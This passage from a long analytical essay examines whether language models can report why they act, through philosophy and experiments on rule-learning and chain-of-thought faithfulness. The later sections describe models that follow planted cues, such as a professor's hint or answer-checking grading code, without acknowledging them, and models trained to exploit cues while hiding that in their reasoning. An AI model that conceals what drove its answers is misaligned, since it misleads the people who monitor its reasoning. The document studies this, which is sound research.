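This looks more like the second machine than the first, because one edit changed many related answers. But Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to rephrased questions, others changed unrelated answers, and the model, GPT-J, is an early one. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited location. The new value may be strong enough to override several separate processes that produced the old answers.

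The example is also a poor case of competence without report. GPT-J can complete the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, so by Dummett's test its knowledge is explicit. Budding calls the knowledge tacit because an observer has to do a lot of work to find it in the network, but that doesn't affect whether the model can state it. A clearer case would be a method that guides a model's answers through one internal state but that the model fails to describe, such as the subtraction in the table task.

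### Having a reason and acting on it

Davies's condition separates a rule that guides behaviour from one that merely fits it. Donald Davidson made a similar distinction about reasons in a 1963 paper that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

In one of Davidson's examples, you want to save Charles pain, and you also want him out of the way. Suppose you persuade him to skip a difficult family meeting. Both desires favour this, but perhaps you acted on only one of them. If only the wish to have him out of the way moved you, your statement that you wanted to spare him is true and gives a good justification for what you did, but it is false as an explanation. Davidson argued that you acted for a reason only if having that reason caused you to act.

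In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru says that most philosophers have since agreed with Davidson that reasons cause actions, although he thinks several opponents have explained the difference without causes. Capraru defends the causal view on other grounds. People often do what they have reason to do, and this would be an astonishing coincidence if their reasons had no effect on their actions. His argument supports the view that reasons generally cause actions, but you can't use it to tell which of your two desires led you to keep Charles away.

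We might try to find out by asking what you would have done with only one of the desires. This works unless either would have been enough on its own. Then removing one makes no difference, and someone who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, some of the invented lender's applications that flipped under neither change may have come from people with both a low income and the wrong postcode, either of which was enough for the model to reject them. Testers would have to change both together to find out.

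A desire can also cause an action without being the reason for it. In a later essay, Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his grip would do this, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it. Without the desire he would have held on, but he didn't let go in order to be rid of the man. Davidson admitted that he couldn't spell out how a desire must cause an action to be the reason for it. Changing a factor can therefore show that it made a difference to an action, but someone who states a reason usually also implies something about how it made that difference.

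Davidson also held that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the person considers best. Someone who sincerely reports their best reason may therefore be wrong about why they acted.

### Justifying and interpreting oneself

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. On their view, people make most decisions by intuitive inference, without thinking about reasons, and look for reasons when they need to defend what they did. If so, people should check their own reasons less carefully than other people's. Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and with Johansson and Hall, the psychologists who ran the choice-blindness experiments. Participants explained their answers to reasoning problems and later saw some of their own arguments presented as another participant's. More than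 half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument.

This is good evidence that people accept weak arguments when they produce them. But the experiment doesn't show how often people's reports of what led them to an answer are false, because arguing that an answer is right is different from reporting what led you to give it. The theory also conflicts with Davidson's less than it may seem, because wanting Charles out of the way can cause you to act even if you never think of it as a reason.

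Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people learn about their own judgments and decisions by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret other people. They have more evidence about themselves because they are aware of their inner speech, mental images and feelings. This account fits the split-brain patient who explained the shovel by mentioning a chicken shed. It can also explain why Morris and colleagues' participants described their own choices of homes more accurately than observers did. The participants may have remembered what they said to themselves while choosing, which would have given them better evidence than the observers had, even without privileged access.

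Such reports could still often be true, as they could on Nisbett and Wilson's view. Carruthers, like Mercier and Sperber, describes how people arrive at their reports, whereas Davidson explains what would make a report true.

### When a coarse report is true

Someone might object that many supposedly false reports are true at a coarser level of description. A programmer who says her program sorts a list alphabetically isn't wrong just because the processor only manipulates ones and zeros. Similarly, a language model's report that it "carries the one" when adding might be true at a coarser level than that of the circuit researchers have traced inside it.

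Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a way to test such claims. Let L be the detailed mechanism and H the coarse account of it. Let i be a change to the mechanism, ω(i) the corresponding change in the coarse account, and τ a translation from states of the mechanism into the terms of the account. The account is correct if

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

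for every change the account covers. In other words, changing the mechanism has the effects that the coarse account predicts.

In one of their examples, a network sees two pairs of shapes and must judge whether they show the same relation. For two circles followed by a square and a triangle, the answer is "no", because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. For a circle and a square followed by a square and a triangle, the answer is "yes", because neither pair matches. The report might be "I check whether each pair matches and then compare the results". To test this, a researcher can record the internal values that supposedly mean "the first pair doesn't match" in the second case and copy them into the network while it processes the first case. If the report is right, the network's answer should switch from "no" to "yes", although the input still begins with two circles.

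Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers found this structure in a trained network. No set of individual units corresponded to the steps, but combinations of units did after the researchers rotated the space of the units' values. So a report can be true of a network even if no single unit does what the report describes.

However, researchers who allow themselves any translation they like can make a mechanism fit an account it shouldn't fit. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the first pair and then computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, without comparing the second pair separately. If we define "the second pair matches" as "the first comparison agrees with the final answer", the circuit fits the three-step account. Many researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, but some small networks store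 information in ways that linear translations would miss.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes explanations that only predict a model's outputs from those that match its causal structure at every stage. A coarse report is correct, then, if each factor or step it names corresponds to part of the mechanism under a translation the testers chose in advance, and changing that part has the effects the report implies. If those changes have no effect or a different one, the report is incorrect, even if it predicts every answer the model gives when the mechanism is left alone.

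This rules out one defence of the lender's model, that "income" is a true but less precise description of its reason because the model uses the postcode to estimate income. A report that names the applicant's income implies that changing the stated income should affect decisions, and it almost never did. A report of "the wealth of the applicant's district" might pass the same test.

Some reports will predict the effects of most changes but not all, so it would make sense to give the proportion they get right instead of calling them true or false. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) warns that if an outcome is very sensitive to fine detail, almost no coarser account may be able to explain it. For example, a general account of how a lender weighs applications may not explain why it rejected someone who missed the cutoff by a rounding error. Making a report vaguer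 doesn't solve this, since a claim like "I weigh all the relevant information" is hard to prove wrong only because it predicts so little.

### Good actions with wrong explanations, and the reverse

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that a language model's competence can diverge from its explanations in either direction, depending on how much the model can observe. He had Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly look at measurements, state a hypothesis, choose a change and see the result. In one task, it tried to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translated them for the processor, using measurements that showed little about what was happening inside the processor. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network and could see directly whether training was going well.

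| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler run, the model predicted that its change would speed up the program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In a training run, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made learning unstable, but its remedy increased the network's error.

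Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions lack a proper *basing relation* to its explanations, meaning that its correct understanding is not why it acts as it does. He contrasts the model, which always has an explanation, with a master craftsman whose actions reliably draw on experience he can't put into words.

The figures should be read with caution. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori also acknowledges that the two tasks differed in more than observability. The best speedup in the cache example was only about 1.3 percent. An appendix reports tests that varied how much of its history the model could see. The average success rate on compiler tasks in those tests was at most 33 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the 72 percent in the main results.

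The experiments also don't test the basing relation. The hypothesis about cache misses was a claim about the processor, and it could be false and still be the reason the model chose that change. People often act on false beliefs, and Davidson would still count those beliefs among their reasons. A failed change also doesn't show that the model ignored its diagnosis, since a doctor can act on a correct diagnosis and still prescribe the wrong drug. To test whether the model based its actions on its explanations, an experimenter would need to replace the stated hypothesis with another and see whether the model then chose a different change.

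## Experiments that train a model on a skill and ask it to state the rule

Nobody had an independent record of why Claude chose each change to the compiler, so its explanations were hard to check. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by choosing a rule themselves, training a model until it follows the rule on new cases, and then asking it what the rule is. Reber did much the same with people. The test cases must also include some where that rule gives a different answer from the other rules the model is likely to have learned.

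### An early test with rules about words

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built a set of tests called ArticulateRules. A model reads strings of five words or digits and labels each one true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". To distinguish each rule from others that could explain the same labels, they altered some strings, for example by changing "cat" to the Spanish "gato" or putting a space inside a word.

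In one version of the test, the model received labelled examples in its prompt and either classified a new string or stated the rule. Sherburn and colleagues scored each model on the three rules for which its classifications were most accurate. GPT-3 labelled 90 percent of altered strings correctly but stated the rule correctly in only 7 percent of trials. GPT-4 labelled 93 percent correctly and stated the rule correctly in 72 percent of trials.

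In the other version, Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 until it correctly labelled more than 90 percent of both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. It then did not state the rule correctly in any of the 200 trials. They then trained it on correct explanations of some rules and tested it on a rule they had left out. Its score stayed at zero for seven of the ten rules and rose above 15 percent for only one. It did better at choosing between a right and a wrong explanation. Similar training brought it above chance on nine of the ten rules, but they warn that a model could do this by picking the option that most resembles the strings.

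These failures would be clear cases of competence without report if GPT-3 had learned the intended rules, but it may not have learned most of them. Sherburn and colleagues trained a version of the model on data that left out one kind of alteration, which adds formatting marks, and then tested it on strings altered that way. It scored above 90 percent for only three of the ten rules. For the other seven, it may have relied on several cues that matched the rule on familiar strings, and a correct description of those cues would have looked like a wrong answer.

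### Rules learned from a prompt

GPT-4's 72 percent is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the examples were still in its prompt when it stated the rule. It could have worked out the rule by reading them, as an outside observer would.

The same limit applies to *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025), which gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini three artificial-language tasks that psychologists had used with people. In one, the models read short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Five took the plural ending *-ka* and the other four each took a different ending. When the models formed plurals of new nouns, o3-mini used *-ka* 76 percent of the time and GPT-4o 42 percent. Asked how it had decided, o3-mini named *-ka* as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. GPT-4o never did, although it reported some regular pattern in 6 runs.

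Another task used sentences of two phrases, each made of a marker word and a content word that goes with it. o3-mini rejected nearly every test sentence, including grammatical ones. In many runs it explained that it had accepted only exact matches to the examples, which seems to be an accurate report of the poor method it used. GPT-4o accepted about 60 percent of the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones, even when their only fault was a marker paired with the wrong word. But it could not say which markers went with which words, or correct a sentence with a wrong pairing. It must have used either the pairings or its record of the example sentences, but it did not mention the pairings when it described the patterns.

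Ma and Xu's last task resembled Reber's. The two models judged 120 letter strings and were told after each one whether they were right. Both improved with practice and did better on the simpler of two grammars. They also answered more questions about that grammar correctly, so their ability to describe a grammar varied with their ability to judge its strings.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, GPT-4 stated its current rule for sorting coloured shapes before it labelled new ones. According to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*, when the task used rules built from "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels matched its stated rules 96.3 percent of the time. GPT-4 recovered the experimenters' exact rule 44.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for a statistical model designed for such tasks.

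The 96.3 percent agreement shows that GPT-4 mostly applied the rule it had just written, but it might not have used that rule if nobody had asked for one. Agreement is also easy to get when few objects belong to the category. Two rules that each pick out one object in ten, and never the same one, still agree on 80 percent of labels. Even so, the gap between the two figures shows that scoring stated rules only against the answer key can be misleading. GPT-4 often stated a rule that was wrong by the answer key but right about its own labels, much like Reber's learners who mentioned pairs of letters.

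### Four tasks, with and without written reasoning

To find out whether a model can report what training has put into its weights, experimenters have to take the examples away before asking. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The experimenters trained the models to answer in a single forward pass, with no written reasoning, on four tasks:

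- putting four to eight whole numbers in ascending order, which served as an easy control
- the table lookup with a hidden subtraction
- Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a four-by-four board, in which each player has one piece and can capture only when moving from a "hot" square in a checkerboard pattern
- chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the first move of the solution.

After the model answered, they asked it to justify its answer. For every task except chess, they also asked it for the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, was given the true rules and graded the explanations.

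Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training. The explanations did not improve on chess or Hot Square Capture, where the models typically invented reasons that contradicted the rules. In one explanation, a move's legality depended on whether the square *between* the two pieces was hot. Both models could usually explain the sorting task, but they sometimes gave a wrong rule, such as alphabetical order. Sorting is easy to explain after the fact because the model can see the sorted list it has just written.

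The board game is weaker evidence than it seems. It has 16 × 15 × 2 = 480 positions, counting whose turn it is, and a player can capture immediately in only 48 of them. With best play, 86 percent of positions are draws. A model could therefore play many positions well by keeping its distance, without using the capture rule that the graders expected it to state. Chess has a related problem because nobody knows how the model picks its moves. A grader can check whether an explanation describes the board correctly and makes sense as chess, but not whether it gives the model's actual reason for the move.

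The experimenters also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, this time letting them reason in words before each move. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, although the experimenters had expected it to become coherent. Before training, both models had said they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama stated incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them.

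Reinforcement learning can make written reasoning more useful when the model already knows how to describe the method. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from successive training stages add long numbers. The other versions reached correct answers more often when given reasoning from the reinforcement-learning version than when given reasoning from earlier versions. Pre-training data contain many explanations of how to carry a digit, but presumably none of how to capture from a hot square.

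### Why the missing subtraction is informative

The table lookup avoids the problems with chess and the board game because the experimenters designed it so that a model can hardly succeed without the step they were asking about. Suppose the first table gives 17 for α and 5 for β, and the second gives green for 12, red for 22 and blue for 17. The instructions contain the tables and the pair of letters but never mention subtraction. The correct output is "green", because 17 minus 5 is 12.

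The experimenters generated new tables for every example, so a model can't have memorised that α and β go with green. Neither number alone leads to green, and adding them would give red. If the next example has the same letters but β is 6, the right colour is the one beside 11. A model that keeps getting such cases right must be computing the difference, or something equivalent such as how far one number is from the other. If its account of the task doesn't mention this, it leaves out part of how the model gets the answer. The post reports this kind of failure as its general result, with sorting as a partial exception.

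The experimenters' variant with addition could not provide similar evidence of success, because the model had named that rule about as often before training as after. By contrast, if a model said "subtract" in 2 percent of trials before training and 60 percent after, guessing could not explain the change. A failure to mention addition would still have been informative, because the model would have missed even the obvious guess.

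### Models that can state what training gave them

Other experimenters have removed the examples and still got correct reports. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled ones, and no training example said which city a label stood for. When asked, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time without any written reasoning.

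They also trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless six-letter name. For a function that divides by three and rounds down, an example might pair the input 19 with the output 6. The model could then write correct definitions of most of the simple functions, though it struggled with more complex ones that combined multiplication and addition. In a further run it did well even on functions such as x + 883, which are probably rare in its pre-training data.

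Their control for guessing is better than a comparison with the untrained model, which often refused to answer. They compared how likely the model was to give a particular definition when asked about the function it described and when asked about the other functions. A model that had learned which 19 functions were in use, but not which name went with which, would give that definition about one time in 19 in both cases. GPT-3.5 did better than this.

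In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on behaviour that fits a character trait, such as choosing risky gambles over safe ones. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Interpretability*, the training data showed only the choices and never described the model as risk-seeking. The models still described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from Betley, Bao and colleagues, in which a model trained on insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure.

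*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these set-ups on other models. In the last one, the model learns to steer a conversation so that the other person says a secret word. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning of every layer with a very small change to a single layer, and reported the layer that worked best.

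| Trained behaviour | Model | Correct self-descriptions, one layer | Correct self-descriptions, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 85% | 82% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 66% | 72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 68% |

The small change shows how little the model needs to learn. If the layer originally turns an input x into Wx, the changed layer computes

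h = Wx + c(a · x)b,

where training sets only the vectors a and b, and c is a fixed scale. Whatever the input, training can only push the layer's output along the single direction b, by an amount that depends on x. Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced even this with a constant vector, which gives every input the same push. With one way of choosing the vector, the models described themselves correctly 100, 87, 66 and 61 percent of the time, about as often as before.

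This suggests that training might give the model a general leaning towards risk, which makes it both pick risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The report would be true, but the model could produce it without using any information about how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues also raise the possibility that training on risky choices makes a model tend to describe itself as risk-seeking. The effect is at least specific to the behaviour. The vectors for risk produced correct self-descriptions about insecure code only 18 to 22 percent of the time, and the vectors for insecure code produced correct self-descriptions about risk about 10 percent of the time.

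A similar account could explain what Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the change. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and repaired versions did. These ratings tracked the models' behaviour, but a tendency to write hostile text may also lead a model to describe itself in hostile terms.

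### Reporting a hundred sets of preferences

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on preferences more detailed than a trait. They invented 100 characters, each making one type of choice between options with five attributes, and randomly assigned each character a weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth, for example, might choose between flats with a weight of −80 for size and 30 for quiet. He picks the option with the higher weighted total, as in the model of choice that Morris and colleagues used, so he tends to avoid large flats. The training data included 50 such choices per character but not the weights.

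Plunkett and colleagues used the models' later choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between the reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

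A correlation of 0.54 shows that the models could report something about most of their trained preferences, but it doesn't by itself show that they could report how large each weight was. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, and a model correctly reports whether each attribute counts for or against an option but always gives the same size, the correlation will be 0.87. If the model gets the direction right only 81 percent of the time, whatever the size of the weight, the correlation will be 0.54.

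When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is harder to interpret because the models' ideas about what a new character would like come largely from common sense, so an outside observer might have guessed the same weights. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect.

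### Why models can state some things and not others

One commenter on the post about the four tasks suggested that a model learns some rules as traits of the character it plays and others as simple pattern-matching. A model trained to choose risky gambles can learn to be a risk-taker, which is a familiar type of person, but no familiar type subtracts numbers in a game with Greek letters and colours. The suggestion fits the results on risk and insecure code. It could also apply to Plunkett and colleagues' characters, since a dislike of large flats is easy to attribute to Macbeth.

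But GPT-3.5 could also state that a function divides by three and rounds down, which is not a character trait. Perhaps a model can report what it learns as a property of any named thing, such as a character, a city or a function. When Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair better than chance but did poorly overall. That task was also harder in other ways, so the missing names may not explain the poor results. A more direct test would be to give the hidden step in the table lookup a meaningless name, train the model as before, and ask it to define the name.

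In the four-task study, the experimenters suspected that narrow training was partly to blame. They used only ten phrasings of each prompt in three of the tasks, and the models often did worse when a task changed slightly. A model trained to sort lists, for instance, had trouble inserting a new number in the right place. Treutlein and colleagues used more varied prompts, and for eight of their functions they also trained on combinations with other functions. Variety may help, but it wasn't enough in ArticulateRules, where GPT-3 trained on many rules and altered strings and still couldn't state any of the ten.

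Training can also damage a model's general ability to explain things. This is a serious problem for the chess results, because after long training the models tended to answer questions about chess with only moves. It doesn't explain the board game result well, because gpt-oss-20b could still say clearly that it didn't know the rules. Models not fine-tuned on the task can also show a gap between what they do and what they report. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model continued a series of points in a roughly straight rising line but called the pattern unclear when asked about it. However, "unclear" may have been the right answer, since the model had only a few points to go on.

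*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, with no special training on the task, shows a gap between its internal values and its answers. A simple classifier could read from those values which abilities a question called for. For 29.6 percent of questions, the classifier was fully correct and the model's own answer was not. The reverse was true for 3.6 percent. The comparison favours the classifier because it had learned from labelled data, while the model saw only four examples.

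Another commenter objected that results from two small models are weak evidence about larger ones. Emil Ryd, who co-wrote the post, replied that gpt-oss-20b was a recent reasoning model. Size may matter, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. But Gemma-2-9B described its risk preference perfectly, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed completely on ArticulateRules. GPT-4o-mini was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o in describing its preferences. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found no detectable gain in self-knowledge at frontier scale when models predicted their own behaviour. That is a different test from stating a trained rule, and the models trained in the rule experiments are all well behind the frontier of late 2026.

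Some of the difference may come from how sensitively the experimenters measured the reports. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on coin flips and asked for the coin's bias. The models often gave the wrong answer, but those trained on a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time assigned more probability to "0.8" than those trained on a 70 percent coin. Treutlein and colleagues could tell from these probabilities alone which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. A grader reading only the models' written answers would have missed much of this. The same check on the table lookup would compare the probability a model gives to "subtract" before and after training.

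A commenter also suggested teaching a model several tasks and then training it to write prompts that let an untrained copy do them. Mathews and colleagues used this method when they had learners of an artificial grammar instruct an unseen partner. The model would have to write one prompt for all the questions in a task, because otherwise it could pass on the answers. The experimenters would also need to compare its prompts with ones written by the untrained copy, because the copy might guess an easy rule, such as addition, without training.

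## Experiments that change a decision's cause and check the reasons a model gives

When experimenters train a rule into a model, they can judge its reports only if it learned the rule they intended. Other experiments avoid this problem by adding a cause to a single decision. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue in the prompt, such as a sentence saying a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and the experimenter can check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment used the same logic, with position as the cue.

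### Planted cues

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this design to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, some of their prompts attributed an answer to a supposed expert, while others arranged the answers to the worked examples in a positional pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

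The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question leads to the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone leads to the answer. Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases that differed in a cue no chain of thought mentioned, and the answers still differed, so something besides the stated reasons must have affected them. The chain of thought may still have played a part, because a cue could lead the model to argue for C, and the argument could then lead it to answer C.

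Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six types of cue to questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning made models exploit cues more often, they acknowledged the cues less than 2 percent of the time, as one might expect when the reward depends only on the answer.

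Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Five of the cues were added text, and these switched 10,276 answers to the one they pointed to. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7 percent of the chains of thought for these answers relied on the cue. Young also used a more lenient method, which accepted any chain of thought containing telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent the rest to three other judge models. The table shows six of the 12 models.

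| Model | Relied on the cue, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged the cue, by the phrase method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The two methods disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the phrase method gave 97.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9 percent. A model can mention the professor's opinion, claim to work the problem out for itself, and then give the professor's answer. Its report isn't faithful in that case, because it mentions the cause of its answer without giving it as a reason.

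The results also depend on which model judges the transcripts. The forum post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* describes a rerun of Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models. The original test found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39 percent of the time. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the rerun found a much higher rate. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, judged the same transcripts and came close to the original figure.

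One transcript shows why judges disagree. The question was about a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who refused insulin, and the cue was grading code that accepted only answer B, seeking a court-appointed guardian. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal. At one point it wrote that it would go with B because of the code, then it returned to its own view, and finally it answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as relying on the code, but Claude 3 Opus did not. In the explanation it gave with its answer, R1 never mentioned the code. It wrote that a guardian would protect an isolated patient, although it had repeatedly rejected that option in its reasoning.

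This gap between the reasoning and the final text appears to be common. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and nobody had asked the models what influenced them.

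Some switches would also have happened without the cue, because almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer. Suppose 20 in 100 runs switch to the cued answer, but an irrelevant sentence would have switched 3 in 100 to the same answer. The cue then explains only 17 of the 20 switches, and a model that acknowledged the cue whenever it caused a switch would score 85 percent. Chen and colleagues corrected for these chance switches, whereas Young compared each cued answer with a single uncued one.

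### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

A model might handle a planted cue differently from anything it meets in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Fifteen leading models, and one that had only been pre-trained, answered each question in 4,834 pairs ten times.

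In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When the question was whether the salt flat is south of the river, the same reasoning should have led to yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. If it had answered the first question by comparing hemispheres, it should have answered the second correctly.

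Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favor either yes or no on questions of that type, and the favored answer had to be wrong for the question it did worse on. By these criteria, 13.49 percent of pairs were counted as unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only two such pairs when allowed a short chain of thought.

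R1's 0.37 percent is compatible with its much higher failure rate in the cue experiments because the two rates have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, including the many where the model had no strong leaning, while Chen and colleagues divided only by the cases where a cue had changed the answer. R1 may often fail to mention a factor that sways it, even if such factors rarely sway it on ordinary questions.

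The contradictions might also come from differences in recall. Models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film depending on the order of the question. If the order changed which date the model recalled, each explanation could be an accurate account of how it got that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't settled the direction of causation, but they favour the view that the model leans towards an answer and then finds support for it, partly because they could detect the leaning inside the network before the reasoning began. The river example fits their view better than a difference in recall, since the model cited the same locations both times and changed only its standard for comparing them.

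### Whether an omission makes a report false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an unmentioned cue is not always evidence of unfaithfulness, because any readable step-by-step account of a network's computation has to leave a great deal out.

Suppose a model answers C partly because a professor favours it and partly because of a sound argument from chemistry. If it reports only the argument, the report is incomplete, but the reason it gives did influence the answer. To test that reason, an experimenter would have to change the argument as well, for example by adding an error to it, and see whether the answer changes. Counting how often the model mentions the professor doesn't test the stated reason. Still, anyone relying on the incomplete report would wrongly expect the same answer without the professor's opinion.

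One pattern in the rerun on thirty models fits this objection. Every model acknowledged a cue more often when it pointed to a wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. A model given a correct cue can often find a good argument for the answer and may then rely on that argument, while a model given a wrong cue has little to cite except the cue. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes correct their own mistakes when they see a question again. When the experimenters dropped questions that a model had ever answered correctly without help, the median gap fell to 19 points.

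*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two ways a cue in the prompt can affect the answer, directly or through the chain of thought. In its main example, a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same. This is a more serious failure than an incomplete report because the written reasoning no longer explains why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

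*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling to find out how a cue affects a model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention the cue. Researchers stop the reasoning at different points, let the model continue many times from each, and compare the answers. In a hypothetical example, a model picks C in 20 of 100 runs without a cue. Researchers take the first half of a chain of thought written with the cue, remove the cue, and let the model finish 100 times. If it now picks C 70 times, much of the cue's influence comes through the text already written, even though that text never mentions the cue. If it picks C 20 times, the cue must act later or through something other than the text.

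### Cues that take some working out

Most planted cues are so simple that a model has no need to write about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether this explains the low rates of acknowledgement. METR, which evaluates AI models, first showed each model a cue on its own and, without letting it write out any reasoning, measured the probability it gave to the answer the cue indicated. Three cues from Anthropic's earlier tests, including the professor's opinion, were trivial for every model, meaning that this probability was at least 99 percent.

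METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email gives the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts without help. The problems had whole-number answers and were not multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

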